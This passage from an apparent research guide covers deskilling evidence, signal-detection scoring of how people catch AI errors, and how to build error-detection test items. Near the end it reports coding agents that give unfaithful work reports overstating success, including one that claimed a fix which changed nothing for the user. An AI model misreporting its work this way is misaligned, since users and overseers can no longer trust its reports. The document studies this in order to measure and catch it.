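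These findings all concern unaided skill. A doctor who finds fewer polyps alone is presumably less likely to notice one that the software has missed, but procedures done without the software can't test this directly. Doctors may also search the screen differently when the software is running. Pedersen and colleagues cite an experiment by Troya and colleagues in which people's eyes travelled a shorter distance across the screen when they had AI help. To measure whether doctors notice the software's misses, researchers would need to show the same doctors recordings that contain such misses before and after months of use.

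### What users notice in themselves

Test scores seldom show how a person's working habits changed. *From Future of Work to Future of Workers* (Ehsan, McNutt and colleagues, 2026) is more informative about this. It reports a year-long study of 42 cancer specialists at a North American hospital group that had introduced AI software for planning radiation treatment. The software drafts a plan for how much radiation each part of the body should receive, and the specialists review and adjust it. The researchers held 24 interviews and five workshops, and sat in on 52 sessions in which staff thought aloud as they worked.

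Radiation treatment planning became 15% faster with the software. But one dosimetrist, a specialist who designs the radiation doses, had normally drafted three or four candidate plans by hand and now often stopped at one or two after seeing the software's suggestion. A senior oncologist said "My intuition is rusting" and explained that he less often sensed immediately that something was wrong with a plan. By the ninth month, at least three dosimetrists said they had become slower at planning by hand.

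The dosimetrist's change of habit resembles a fall in the checking rate, because she had fewer plans of her own to compare with the software's and so fewer chances to notice when its plan was worse. Ehsan and colleagues saw no resulting errors, and the plans stayed within acceptable bounds.

Some staff seem to have learned where the software was weak. One senior oncologist ignored its plan for a patient with unusual anatomy because it had not accounted for the patient's circumstances. Ehsan and colleagues report that experienced staff generally knew when to distrust the software, while less experienced staff sometimes felt secure even in complex cases. This suggests that the effect of months of use may depend on what people knew beforehand.

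The evidence of lost skill is much thinner than the evidence of changed habits. It consists mainly of self-reports, plus an informal workshop exercise in which a couple of dosimetrists made a plan without the software but took longer than they used to. The study had no comparison group of staff who had never used the software. The researchers also intervened partway through, when staff became uneasy, by adding a display of who had changed earlier plans and why. Staff said that seeing colleagues override the software made them more careful, so the year-long study does not show what would have happened without the display.

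*AI, Metacognition, and the Verification Bottleneck* (Hümmer, Durner and colleagues, 2026) reports a smaller study that surveyed students and staff at a German university campus three times over about six months. The share who used AI every day rose from 52% in the first survey to 96% in the third. Each survey combined self-reports with a test of four mathematical problems. People who used ChatGPT on a problem also said whether they thought the solution was right and whether they could prove it.

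The study reports accuracy of 95.2%, 81.0%, 66.7% and 47.8% on four problems of increasing difficulty, from a simple percentage to an optimisation problem with constraints, so these figures do not show a decline over time. On the hardest problem, the share of people who believed their solution was correct was 34.6 percentage points higher than the share who had it right. This overconfidence matters for checking because people who already feel sure have little reason to look again.

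The survey provides little evidence about change, however. It had 21 respondents the first time, 36 the second and 23 the third. Some people left and others joined, so a difference between rounds may only reflect who answered. Hümmer and colleagues ran no statistical tests and had no comparison group without AI. Wrong answers also don't show whether respondents missed ChatGPT's mistakes, since they may have made their own.

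### Answers, explanations and what remains afterwards

Randomised experiments avoid most of these problems, but they are brief. *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (Liu, Christian and colleagues, 2026) reports three, run online with 1,222 people in total. In the first two, participants worked through fraction problems such as 5/6 − 1/3. Some had OpenAI's GPT-5 in a sidebar. The researchers had given it each problem and its solution, so participants could get the right answer just by typing "answer?". After about a dozen problems, the researchers removed the sidebar without warning, and everyone solved three more alone.

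In the first experiment, people who had used the AI solved 57% of the final problems and the others solved 74%. Part of this gap came from how the researchers excluded participants. They dropped anyone who solved fewer than three of the practice problems, which removed 43 of 163 people from the group without AI but only 6 of 191 from the group with it, because the AI let weaker participants pass. In the second experiment, they screened everyone with a short test beforehand instead, and the gap shrank to six percentage points (71% against 77%). In a third experiment, on reading comprehension, people who had used the AI scored 76% and the others scored 89%.

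People who had lost the AI also gave up more often. In the first experiment, they skipped 20% of the final problems, compared with 11% in the other group. In the reading experiment, they skipped 8%, compared with 1%. The difference in the second experiment was small enough that it could have been due to chance. Skipping carried no penalty, so it reflects willingness to try as well as ability. If the same reluctance affects checking, users might stop verifying the AI's outputs before they lose any ability to do so.

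At the end of the second experiment, Liu and colleagues asked the participants who had AI how they had used it. The table compares these participants' later unaided scores with their pretest scores.

| Use of the AI | Share of AI group | Final problems solved alone | Change since first test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mainly to get answers | 61% | 65% | −11 points |
| For hints or clarification | 27% | 76% | +5 points |
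| Not at all | 12% | 89% | +11 points |
| No AI available | n/a | 77% | +1 point |

Nearly all the harm was among people who asked for answers. But participants chose how to use the AI, and those who ignored it may have been more determined from the start, even though the groups scored about the same on the first test. People who took hints ended up level with those who had no AI, so hints seem to have done no damage, but there is no sign that they taught anything extra.

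In *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development*, Wu, Belem and colleagues (2026) randomly varied people's use of AI. Their 124 participants solved logic puzzles that required putting six objects in order. During the middle part of the hour-long session, some could exchange either a small or a large number of points for a hint that revealed where one object belonged. A simulated AI supplied the hints and was always right.

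People bought about twice as many hints when they were cheap. Participants who never had access to hints improved by 1.95 correctly placed objects per minute from the first part of the session to the last, when nobody had help, compared with 1.66 for those with expensive hints and 1.32 for those with cheap ones. The difference between the cheap-hint and no-hint groups is statistically significant only under a lenient test. By the end, all groups were equally accurate, but people who had bought cheap hints took about 20 seconds longer per puzzle than those who never had access to them. The experiment suggests that hints slowed learning, but gives no evidence that anyone lost a skill they already had.

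Wu and colleagues also tried to predict each person's final unaided performance from their results when help was available. The predictions were too high for people who had bought hints and slightly too low for the rest. An employer who judged trainees by their assisted work would make the same mistake.

Two other experiments found losses after AI use. Judy Shen and Alex Tamkin (2026) had software developers learn an unfamiliar programming library. Those who used AI scored substantially worse on a later test without it, according to Contractor and Reyes's *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026). Wu and colleagues add that the losses extended to reading and debugging code. Debugging is the skill in these experiments closest to error detection, since it means finding what is wrong with a program. Hamsa Bastani and colleagues (2025) gave high-school students in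 Turkey GPT-4 for mathematics practice, and the students later did worse without it. A second version, which gave teacher-written hints and withheld solutions, reduced the harm.

Contractor and Reyes gave 211 students at Middlebury College in Vermont 35 minutes to learn about blockchain, carbon capture or gene editing and write an essay on it. A random half of the sessions allowed AI. Everyone then took a test without AI, and nearly all took another a week later. Students who had been allowed AI scored 7.2 percentage points higher on the first test (0.28 standard deviations) than the other group, which averaged 56.3%. A week later they were 3.9 points ahead (0.21 standard deviations), though that gap could more easily be due to chance.

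Rule-breaking may account for part of the immediate gain. Students in the AI group more often admitted to breaking the rules, for instance by consulting outside material during the first test. When Contractor and Reyes excluded the students who admitted this, the gain fell to 0.15 standard deviations. They found no violations in the second session, so rule-breaking is less likely to have inflated the later, smaller gain.

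Several differences between the experiments could explain why these students gained and others lost. One is that the tests covered different kinds of knowledge. A chatbot's explanation of carbon capture contains the facts needed for a test on carbon capture, whereas a person who copies 1/2 as the answer to 5/6 − 1/3 learns nothing about common denominators. Incentives differed too. The Middlebury students knew that a test was coming and earned a lottery ticket for every correct answer, while Liu and colleagues told participants that their pay did not depend on getting problems right. The fixed 35 minutes may also have helped, because students with AI worked as long as the others but spent less of the time writing and more of it reading and searching.

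What people asked the AI to do probably matters most. Chat logs show that 56% of the Middlebury students who were allowed AI had it explain concepts, and 29% had it draft text. Contractor and Reyes grouped the AI users by how they had used it. A week later, students who had used it only for explanations and similar help were still 0.24 standard deviations ahead of students without AI. Those who had let it do the work wrote much better essays in the first session, but they lost that advantage when they wrote without it, and their test scores were if anything below average. This last group was only a handful of people, 9% of the AI users, so their results could easily have come out differently.

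Better evidence comes from experiments that randomly assign some people to be steered towards one kind of use. Contractor and Reyes identified six, including the one by Bastani and colleagues. In four, learners steered towards explanations or doing the work themselves later scored 0.13 to 0.78 standard deviations higher than learners who used the same AI without steering. In the other two, steering made no clear difference. This supports the idea that copying answers deprives people of practice, though the effect evidently depends on how the steering works.

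Asking for explanations may not make users better at catching errors. In the experiments by Liu and Wu and their colleagues, the AI always had the right answer, so participants who trusted it completely lost nothing while it was available. Wrong answers can also come with explanations, and in the conversations that Jones and colleagues arranged, fluent arguments led many students to abandon correct answers. A user who asks for explanations might therefore keep her grasp of fractions and still accept a well-argued mistake. To test this, experimenters would have to put some wrong solutions in the sidebar and see who noticed.

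## How to score error detection

Suppose an experimenter mixes wrong outputs with right ones and asks users to flag every output they think is wrong. Each judgement then has one of four outcomes.

| | User flags the output | User accepts it |
|---|---|---|
| Output is wrong | Hit | Miss |
| Output is right | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The catch rate, *H*, is the number of hits divided by the number of wrong outputs. The false-alarm rate, *F*, is the number of false alarms divided by the number of right outputs.

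A catch rate means little without the false-alarm rate. In *Beyond AI advice*, Berger, Analytis and colleagues (2026) reanalysed ten datasets in which people judged items such as skin lesions, deepfake videos and hotel reviews with advice from an AI. When the AI contradicted a person's own answer, people rejected its advice 80% of the time if it was wrong, but also 66% of the time if it was right. The high catch rate came mostly from people keeping their first answer.

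Peh, Dodgson and colleagues (2026) point out in *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* that a test that counts only the errors people catch would reward them for being suspicious. They are developing a commercial test of how well people work with AI. Its checking tasks put true but surprising statements next to the errors, and to meet the passing standard, a candidate must catch the errors and leave the correct statements alone.

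### Sensitivity and criterion

Signal-detection theory uses the two rates to calculate separate scores for skill and suspicion. It assumes that every output raises some doubt in the user. Wrong outputs raise more doubt on average, but a right output that looks odd can raise more doubt than a wrong one that looks fine. The user flags an output when her doubt passes a threshold.

Sensitivity, *d′*, is the distance between the average doubt that wrong outputs raise and the average doubt that right outputs raise, in standard deviations. The criterion, *c*, is how far the threshold lies above the midpoint between those averages. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (2026) gives the standard formulas, which assume that doubt follows a normal distribution with the same spread for both kinds of output:

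*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −[*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)] / 2

The function *z* turns a proportion into a number of standard deviations, so *z*(0.5) is 0, *z*(0.84) is about 1 and *z*(0.16) is about −1. The formulas follow from setting the average for right outputs at 0, the average for wrong outputs at *d′* and the threshold at *t*. The share of right outputs above the threshold gives *z*(*F*) = −*t*, and the share of wrong outputs above it gives *z*(*H*) = *d′* − *t*. Subtracting *z*(*F*) from *z*(*H*) gives *d′*. The midpoint between the averages is *d′*/2, so *c* is *t* − *d′*/2, which equals the second formula.

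The formulas fail when a user catches every error or raises no false alarms, because *z* is infinite at 0 and 1. The usual remedy, the log-linear correction, adds a half to each count:

*H* = (hits + 0.5) / (wrong outputs + 1)

*F* = (false alarms + 0.5) / (right outputs + 1)

Some researchers apply the correction only to rates of exactly 0 or 1, as *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026) did when testing whether people could tell AI teammates from human ones. In a comparison over months, it is safer to correct every score, so that the same rule applies to everyone at every test. The number of outputs should also stay the same, because a shorter test in month 6 would make the best users appear to have got worse. With the correction, a perfect score on 20 wrong and 20 right outputs gives a *d′* of 3.96, but a perfect score on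 five of each gives only 2.77.

Suppose the paralegal judges 20 wrong and 20 right summaries in month 0, and flags 12 of the wrong ones (hits) and 4 of the right ones (false alarms). Her corrected rates are 12.5/21 = 0.595 and 4.5/21 = 0.214, which give *z* values of 0.24 and −0.79. Her *d′* is therefore 1.03 and her *c* is 0.28. The table compares these scores with two possible results six months later.

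| | Hits out of 20 | False alarms out of 20 | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Month 0 | 12 | 4 | 1.03 | 0.28 |
| Month 6, fewer flags of both kinds | 8 | 1 | 1.22 | 0.85 |
| Month 6, fewer hits only | 8 | 4 | 0.55 | 0.52 |

Her catch rate falls from 60% to 40% in both cases. The drop points to lost skill only if she still has 4 false alarms, because she is then catching fewer bad summaries while rejecting as many good ones, and her sensitivity has nearly halved. If she has only 1 false alarm, she has become more reluctant to flag anything, but she separates wrong summaries from right ones at least as well as before.

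The criterion rises in the second case too, which could mislead an evaluator who looks at *c* alone. The user's unchanged false-alarm rate shows that she needs no more doubt than before to flag a summary. But wrong summaries now raise less doubt, which lowers the midpoint, so the same threshold lies further above it.

A single user's scores are also very noisy. With 20 outputs of each kind, the standard error of *d′* is about 0.4, so even the fall from 1.03 to 0.55 could easily be due to chance. Evaluators need to average such changes over many users before they can conclude much.

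Measured sensitivity can also fall because a user has stopped reading some of the outputs. If the paralegal reads only half the summaries in month 6 and accepts the rest unread, she will have about 6 hits and 2 false alarms. Her *d′* drops to 0.68, although she is as good as ever at judging the summaries she reads, because *d′* is calculated as if she had read them all. Evaluators therefore have to record which outputs a user opened, or require a check of each one, before they treat a lower *d′* as a loss of skill.

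*Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination* (2026) uses the two scores to check whether analysts got better at spotting AI-generated images or just answered "AI" more often. The training session could have encouraged them to answer "AI" because it used 50 generated images and only 7 real ones. After training, their *d′* had risen by 0.36. Their criterion had fallen by 0.12, a change small enough to be chance, so a greater readiness to answer "AI" could not explain the improvement. Some analysts took the two test sets in the opposite order from the others, so that any difference in difficulty between the sets would cancel out.

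### How rarity alone lowers the catch rate

Laboratory observers report fewer targets when targets are rare, as the studies of visual search showed. Signal-detection theory predicts how far a perfectly rational user would go in that direction. Peh and colleagues give the rule. The user should flag an output when the evidence in front of her is at least *β* times as likely to come from a wrong output as from a right one, where

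*β* = (share right / share wrong) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here the loss from a false alarm includes the forgone benefit of accepting a correct output, and the loss from a miss includes the forgone benefit of catching an error. Under the equal-spread assumption, the best criterion is *c* = ln(*β*)/*d′*. The catch rate is then Φ(*d′*/2 − *c*) and the false-alarm rate is Φ(−*d′*/2 − *c*), where Φ is the standard normal cumulative distribution function.

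Take a user with a *d′* of 1.5 who considers a miss and a false alarm equally costly.

| Share of outputs that are wrong | *β* | Best criterion | Catch rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 4 | 0.92 | 43% | 4.7% |
| 2% | 49 | 2.59 | 3% | 0.04% |

In the first row, a thousand outputs contain 200 errors, of which she catches about 86. In the second row, they contain 20, and she will probably catch one or none. Her skill is the same in both rows, but in the second she has stopped flagging because almost every flag would be a false alarm.

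This is rational only if the assumed costs are right. If a missed error costs ten times as much as a false alarm, *β* for the second row falls to 4.9 and the best catch rate is 38%. A wrong renewal date in a filed contract probably costs a law firm far more than a needless second look, so a paralegal who caught only 3% of errors would be setting her criterion badly, even if her skill were intact.

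If the catch rate falls as a model improves, the product team can't tell from that figure alone whether users have lost skill. In tests, evaluators can keep the share of wrong outputs constant across waves and compare *d′* as well as the catch rate.

Developers can also check whether *d′* is independent of suspicion in their own task. *Represented but misread* (2026) did this with language models that had to judge whether texts were AI-written. The models were told that 20%, 50% or 80% of the texts were AI-written, which should change the criterion but not sensitivity. A developer could tell randomly chosen groups of users different error rates and see whether *d′* is the same across groups.

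### Measures of reliance

Many studies score how people use AI advice instead of how well they flag errors, and some reverse the labels for hits and false alarms. Berger and colleagues call it a "hit" when a person follows correct advice and a "false alarm" when a person follows wrong advice. Their hit rate is therefore 1 − *F* in the notation used here, and their false-alarm rate is 1 − *H*. This reversal leaves *d′* unchanged but flips the sign of *c*, so a positive *c* in their scoring means a tendency to reject advice.

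In their pooled figures, people followed 34% of the correct advice that contradicted them and 20% of the wrong advice that did. With their labels, which treat correct advice as the signal, *d′* is about 0.43 and *c* is about +0.63. With errors as the signal, *c* is about −0.63. Someone who read +0.63 as if errors were the signal would conclude that people were too slow to reject the AI's advice, when they were too quick. The word "lenient" can cause the same confusion. Peh and colleagues describe overreliance as a criterion that is too lenient, meaning lenient towards the AI, but in signal detection a lenient criterion usually means that a person flags readily.

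In *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, Raees and Papangelis (2026) reviewed 22 experiments on whether people rely on AI appropriately and found little agreement on how to measure it. Sixteen reported the accuracy of final decisions, eight reported agreement with the AI, and eight reported switching. About half measured both relative AI reliance and relative self-reliance. Most of the experiments treated each interaction as a separate event, and the reviewers note that few researchers have studied how reliance develops over time.

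*Knowing About Knowing* (He, Kuiper and Gadiraju, 2023) used all of these measures with 249 participants. Each participant answered a multiple-choice logic question alone, then saw the AI's answer and could change their own. The first four rows of the table describe experiments of this kind.

| Measure | Calculation | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement rate | Final answers that match the AI's / all answers | Whether the AI was right, and whether the user needed it |
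| Switching rate | Switches to the AI's answer / first answers that differed from the AI's | Whether the AI was right |
| Relative AI reliance | Switches to the right answer / cases where the user began wrong and the AI was right | How the user treats wrong advice |
| Relative self-reliance | Right answers kept / cases where the user began right and the AI was wrong | Errors on questions the user could not answer alone |
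| Weight of advice | (final estimate − first estimate) / (advice − first estimate) | Whether the advice was right, and anything that is not a number |
| Willingness to pay | The most a user would pay to use the AI for a task | Whether the user recognises an error in a given output |

The rates Berger and colleagues found correspond to switching in about 29% of disagreements. People who switched at random that often, without evaluating the advice, would get the same score.

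Relative self-reliance is the closest measure to a catch rate, but it can hide a decline over months. Suppose an assistant gives 20 wrong answers in each test. In month 0, a user has the right answer beforehand for 12 of them and keeps it for 9. By month 6 she has lost some unaided skill, so she has the right answer beforehand for only 4 and keeps it for 3. Her relative self-reliance is 75% both times, though she resisted nine wrong answers in the first test and only three in the second. The measure also doesn't count cases where a user starts with a wrong answer, sees that the AI's different answer is wrong too, and works out the right one.

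Relative self-reliance can also be very imprecise. A study by He and colleagues gave participants questions in batches of six, with wrong advice on two of them. A participant's score for a batch could therefore only be 0, 50% or 100%, or undefined if they had answered neither of those two questions correctly at first.

Weight of advice works for numerical estimates. If the shop owner expects to sell 200 loaves, the assistant predicts 300 and he settles on 250, he has moved 50 loaves across a gap of 100, so the weight is 50/100, or 0.5. The weight is the same whether or not the prediction was any good. The appendix of the review by Raees and Papangelis prints this fraction upside down and also misprints the formula for relative self-reliance.

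*Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty* (Anthis, Cha and colleagues, 2026) measured willingness to pay for an AI tool. The 577 participants watched the tool attempt ten diagrams and fail on one, three or five. They then bid for the chance to use it on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. A random price decided whether each bid was high enough, so participants had no reason to misstate what the tool was worth to them.

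Average bids were 27, 24 and 21 cents after one, three and five failures. Someone who expected the tool to keep succeeding at the rate they had seen, and who cared only about average winnings, would have bid 45, 35 and 25 cents. The bids therefore fell less as failures increased than this calculation predicts, although they may also reflect caution and doubts about writing a good prompt. Because participants bid before seeing what the tool would produce, the method can measure what they expect from an AI in general but not whether they would notice a particular faulty diagram.

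### Noticing, locating and correcting an error

Langer, Baum and Schlicker argue in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems* that oversight requires reliable detection of errors and effective intervention. A flag shows only detection. The paralegal might sense that a summary is wrong but blame the termination date when the renewal date is wrong. Or she might find the wrong date but replace it with another incorrect one.

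A test can score these steps separately by asking users to flag faulty outputs, mark the faulty passage in each and correct it. Suppose the paralegal flags 12 of 20 faulty summaries, marks the right passage in 9 of them and corrects 6. Her catch rate is 60%, but she has corrected only 30% of the errors. If she loses practice in reading contracts, the number she can correct might fall before the number she notices. Peh and colleagues count a hit only when a candidate corrects the error, so a lower score on their measure would not show which step the candidate had failed.

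Ibrahim and colleagues note that users can accept part of an answer and reject the rest, so the scorer must also decide what counts as one output. If the unit is a whole summary, the paralegal gets a hit for flagging a faulty one even when she suspected the wrong sentence. If the unit is a sentence, a 30-sentence summary with one mistake counts as one wrong item and 29 right ones, which makes errors much rarer in the test. Evaluators need to use the same unit in every wave.

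*EduPanel* (Dong, Lin and Lee, 2026) shows why noticing an error and acting on it need separate scores. EduPanel is an AI system that rates teaching videos from 1 to 5 on qualities such as factual accuracy and pacing. Twelve people with teaching experience first rated 12 videos on ten qualities. They then saw EduPanel's scores and reasons, said on a five-point scale how far they agreed with each one, and could revise their own ratings. The researchers had changed some of EduPanel's scores by at least two points. They told participants that EduPanel could be wrong but didn't mention the planted errors.

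The analysis used 26 planted errors and 80 scores that were close to the correct rating. If an agreement of 1 or 2 counts as a flag, the experts caught 44% of the planted errors and wrongly flagged 10% of the good scores. These pooled rates give a *d′* of about 1.13 and a *c* of about 0.72, so the experts were fairly able to tell bad scores from good ones but flagged cautiously. Dong and colleagues left out six scores that EduPanel had gotten badly wrong by itself, so the result covers only planted errors.

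The experts revised 21% of their own ratings after seeing a planted error and 17% after seeing a good score. Dong and colleagues conclude that experts often recognised a bad output without changing their ratings. But these revision rates are a weak test of whether experts can correct the AI's errors. The experts had rated each video before seeing EduPanel's score, so those who spotted a planted error had good reason to keep their own rating. The data can't distinguish them from experts who missed the error and also kept their rating. To measure correction, the researchers would have had to ask the experts to correct EduPanel's score.

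Peh and colleagues test whether people have read the work they accept. After a candidate submits a piece of work, the researchers switch off the AI and ask short questions about what the work says. An answer counts as right if it describes the work accurately, even where the work is mistaken. If a paralegal cannot say what renewal date her own summary gives, she probably never checked the date.

### Confidence, time and severity

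A yes-or-no flag shows a user's judgement at only one level of suspicion. If she rates how sure she is that each output is wrong, evaluators can calculate *H* and *F* at every cut-off on the rating scale. Plotting these pairs gives a curve. The area under the curve (AUC) is the chance that she rates a randomly chosen wrong output higher than a randomly chosen right one, with ties counting as half. Guessing gives an AUC of 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

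The experts who used EduPanel had an AUC of 0.77. When doubt is normally distributed with equal spread, an AUC converts to sensitivity by the formula *d′* = √2 × *z*(AUC), which *Represented but misread* also uses. The formula gives the experts a *d′* of about 1.04, close to the 1.13 calculated from their flags. A large gap between the two figures would have suggested that the equal-spread assumption did not fit. Studies with only yes-or-no flags sometimes report *A′*, which also runs from 0.5 to 1. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) calculates it from a single pair of rates.

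Comparing users' confidence with their results can also show whether they know how well they are doing. After each batch of questions, He et al. asked participants how many they thought they had answered correctly, then subtracted the true number. An error-detection test could similarly ask users how many wrong outputs they think they missed.

Review time is useful supporting evidence but a poor score. Peh and colleagues record it but don't count it toward the result, because a candidate who passes on the AI's work unread will always be fastest. If the paralegal takes half as long per summary in month 6 and her *d′* has not fallen, she may have learned where to look. If her hits and false alarms have both dropped, she is more likely to be skipping summaries.

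Errors also differ in severity. Suppose a test contains 15 slips weighted 1 each and 5 serious errors weighted 10 each, for a total weight of 65. A user who catches 12 slips and no serious errors has the same 60% catch rate as a user who catches 7 slips and all 5 serious errors. Weighted by severity, their catch rates are 18% and 88%. Evaluators should set the weights before anyone takes the test and report the unweighted rate as well, because a few heavily weighted errors can dominate the result.

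Peh and colleagues use a cap instead of weights, so a serious error limits the result however good the rest of the work is. They call an error serious only if it would mislead the recipient or harm the organisation, a marker can point to it, and a competent person working without AI would almost never make it. They have tried the grading rules only on simulated candidates so far.

The size of the errors affects scores even when every error counts equally. Experts in the EduPanel study caught 29% of planted errors that were off by two points, 41% of those off by three and 55% of those off by four. If a later test contained more small errors than an earlier one, catch rates and *d′* would fall even if the users' ability had not changed.

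## How to build the test items

All of these scores require outputs that the evaluators know to be right or wrong. If the paralegal takes one test in month 0 and another in month 6, the two tests must also be equally hard.

### Tasks whose answers can be established

Evaluators should start with work that users already give the assistant, such as contract summaries at a law firm or code changes at a software company. They must then discard tasks whose answers nobody can settle. For their study of human oversight, Shi and colleagues required answer keys that were at least 90% correct and tasks on which a screening model scored below 70%, which left room for the model to make mistakes. They reviewed more than forty datasets and kept eight.

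Even an answer key that is 90% correct distorts scores on a test of error detection. Suppose one in ten of the outputs it lists as wrong is actually right, and one in ten of those it lists as right is actually wrong. A user who judged every output correctly would then get a catch rate of 90%, a false-alarm rate of 10% and a *d′* of only 2.56. If the evaluators wrote a more accurate key for month 6, her score would rise even though she made no mistakes in either test.

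Answers that look objective can still be hard to label. Venkat and Anjali (2026), in *Does a Governed Confidence Score Know When a Text-to-SQL Answer Is Right?*, had OpenAI's GPT-5.1 answer questions by querying databases and used another model to grade the answers. Regrading the same answers with a rebuilt grader raised measured accuracy from 72.9% to 82.6%. A vote among experts can also miss an error. One of the teaching videos that Dong and colleagues used put DNA replication at the wrong stage of the cell cycle, and all 12 experts accepted the explanation when they rated the video without AI.

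Items can be judged most reliably when they include all the evidence needed. For example, if a contract summary comes with the contract, two people can check it independently and a third can settle any disagreement. But a test made up only of such items could miss a decline in skill from lack of practice, which should mainly affect users' ability to catch errors that take expertise to see. Some items should therefore require professional knowledge, for example to notice that a contract lacks a clause it ought to have. Specialists should agree on the correct answers to these items before anyone takes the test.

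### Planted errors and natural errors

A *planted error* is a mistake that evaluators deliberately put into an output, and a *natural error* is one that the assistant made itself. Planting lets evaluators choose each error's type, location and severity. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, used planted errors because natural ones are hard to control. They took correct step-by-step solutions, put one error into each of 42 and checked every one by hand. Participants had to pick the faulty step and then name the type of error from five options, three of which never applied. Their answers helped show whether they had found the error or were only suspicious.

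Planting errors can go wrong in several ways. Dong and colleagues altered 34 of their AI's scores but could use only 26, because the other eight lacked a clear expert consensus or required knowledge from outside the video. Asking a model to write the errors may not work either. When Peh and colleagues told their model to state a falsehood about a document, it refused all five times and sometimes explained why, which would have given the error away. They now use code to insert errors after the model has replied.

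A more serious worry is that planted errors may be easier to catch than natural ones. Venkat and Anjali tested automatic checks that could withhold doubtful answers from the user. When they planted eight kinds of error in correct answers, the checks withheld 70% to 100% of the altered answers, depending on the kind of error. The checks had withheld 33% to 42% of the same answers before the errors were added, so the increase was 37 to 65 percentage points. Among answers GPT-5.1 produced without planted errors, the checks withheld 44% of the wrong ones and 36% of the right ones, a difference of only 8 points.

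These were automatic checks, and some had been designed for exactly the kinds of error that the researchers planted, so people may not show such a large gap. But an example Venkat and Anjali give of a natural error would probably fool people too. A model has to count the sites in one state that hold a certain chemical. It counts the rows that name the state in the location column and answers 2. The organisation stopped filling in that column years ago, and the true answer is 213. The query runs and the arithmetic is correct, so nothing in the answer looks odd.

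Planted errors may cover too narrow a range even when they look real. In *Simulating Students' Java Programming Errors with Large Language Models* (2026), a model wrote faulty programs imitating students. Annotators judged 84% of the programs to be human-written and rated their errors as more plausible than real students' errors. But 68% of the model's errors were of two kinds, mistakes in conditions and mistakes at boundaries. Of the real students' errors, 28% fit none of the named categories.

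Natural errors are realistic but scarce. If an assistant gets 2% of its summaries wrong, evaluators must check about 1,000 summaries to find 20 errors, which takes 250 hours at 15 minutes each. *Tricky²* (2026), a collection of faulty programs, uses planted bugs because collecting natural ones at scale was infeasible. A developer can search its own records for natural errors, and at least some of them should come from a random sample that experts have checked in full. Starting with outputs that users complained about would save time, but users already catch those errors, so a test built from them would be too easy.

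Evaluators can also combine the two approaches. They can take an output with a natural error and correct only the faulty words, which gives them a realistic wrong output and a matching right one. They can use planted errors for kinds of mistake that are too rare to collect, and score natural and planted errors separately. If users catch 70% of planted errors and 40% of natural ones, the planted score is a poor guide to how many mistakes they miss at work. It could still show change over time if the two scores rise and fall together.

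### Classes of error

The classification below groups errors by what a user must do to find them. It has few enough classes that evaluators can include all of them in every wave.

| Class | Example | How a user could find it |
|---|---|---|
| False fact | A summary gives the wrong notice period | Compare it with the contract |
| Invented source | A brief cites a case that does not exist | Look up the case |
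| Faulty step | A calculation adds a discount instead of subtracting it | Work through the steps |
| Omission | A summary leaves out a penalty clause | Read the contract and notice what is missing |
| Code that runs but is wrong | A report counts refunds as sales | Test it on a case with a known answer |
| False report of work done | An agent reports that it fixed a fault that is still there | Inspect the result instead of the report |

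The table excludes code that crashes, since the crash reveals the error. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) gave 36 people programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes produced correct code, sometimes code that failed its checks, and sometimes faulty code that passed them. Participants readily identified the visible failures but often missed the silent defects, while feeling highly confident. A test with many visible failures would therefore overstate how well users catch errors.

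False reports of work matter more as assistants do longer tasks alone. In *Characterizing and Detecting Unfaithful Work Reports by Coding Agents* (2026), 69% of the unfaithful claims overstated success. One agent raised a program's default limit on search results from 100 to 20,000 and told the user to search again to see everything. The search page still requested 100 results, so the user would have seen no more than before. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (2026) notes that Anthropic and OpenAI have begun to track this behaviour in their own models.

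Planted errors should be no easier to notice than real ones. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026), participants who reviewed the steps of an agent that operates a computer missed small errors that had large effects. Evaluators can record the size of each error and keep the mix of sizes the same in every wave of testing.

### An item and its correct twin

The following item tests for a false fact. The user sees this extract from a contract:

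> 9.1 This Agreement runs for two years from the Start Date.
>
> 9.2 It then renews for further terms of one year, unless either party gives written notice of non-renewal at least 90 days before the current term ends.
>
> 9.3 If a party commits a material breach, the other party may terminate this Agreement by giving 30 days' written notice.

Next to it is the assistant's summary:

The agreement lasts two years and then renews a year at a time. A party that does not want it to renew must say so in writing at least 30 days before the term ends. If one party commits a material breach, the other can terminate on 30 days' written notice.

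The correct twin is the same except that its second sentence has "90 days". The user says whether anything in the summary is wrong and how sure she is. If she flags an error, she marks the faulty words and writes a correction. The answer key lists the error as serious, because a client who relied on the summary could give notice two months too late and be bound for another year.

A random half of the users see the faulty summary of a contract and the rest see the correct version, so each contract supplies data on both hits and false alarms. If evaluators used different contracts for the faulty and correct summaries, users might flag more of the faulty ones only because those contracts were more confusing. Lim and colleagues similarly rotated correct and faulty versions among their participants.

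Twins should not differ in ways that give the error away. A summary with an omission is shorter than its correct twin, so the evaluators should cut something unimportant from the twin too. They can also show the summaries, without the contracts, to a few people who will not take the test and ask which summaries contain errors. If these people do better than chance, the wording or length is revealing the answer.

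### How many outputs should be wrong

A test in which half the outputs are wrong measures skill efficiently. Forty outputs give a user 20 chances to catch an error and 20 to raise a false alarm, whereas at an error rate of 2% the user would have to judge about 1,000 outputs to see 20 errors. Users taking the 40-output test know that errors are common and must give a verdict on every output, so their scores mostly reflect whether they can recognise an error when they look for one.

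In ordinary use, people also have to stay vigilant after seeing, say, fifty good summaries in a row, so their catch rate will probably be lower at work than in a test with 50% errors. Caruso and colleagues found that observers' criterion rose by about half a standard deviation for every ten percentage points added to the gap in frequency between common and rare targets. Since rarity mainly shifts the criterion, *d′* from the test may still apply at work even though the catch rate does not, but a developer should check this with its own users.

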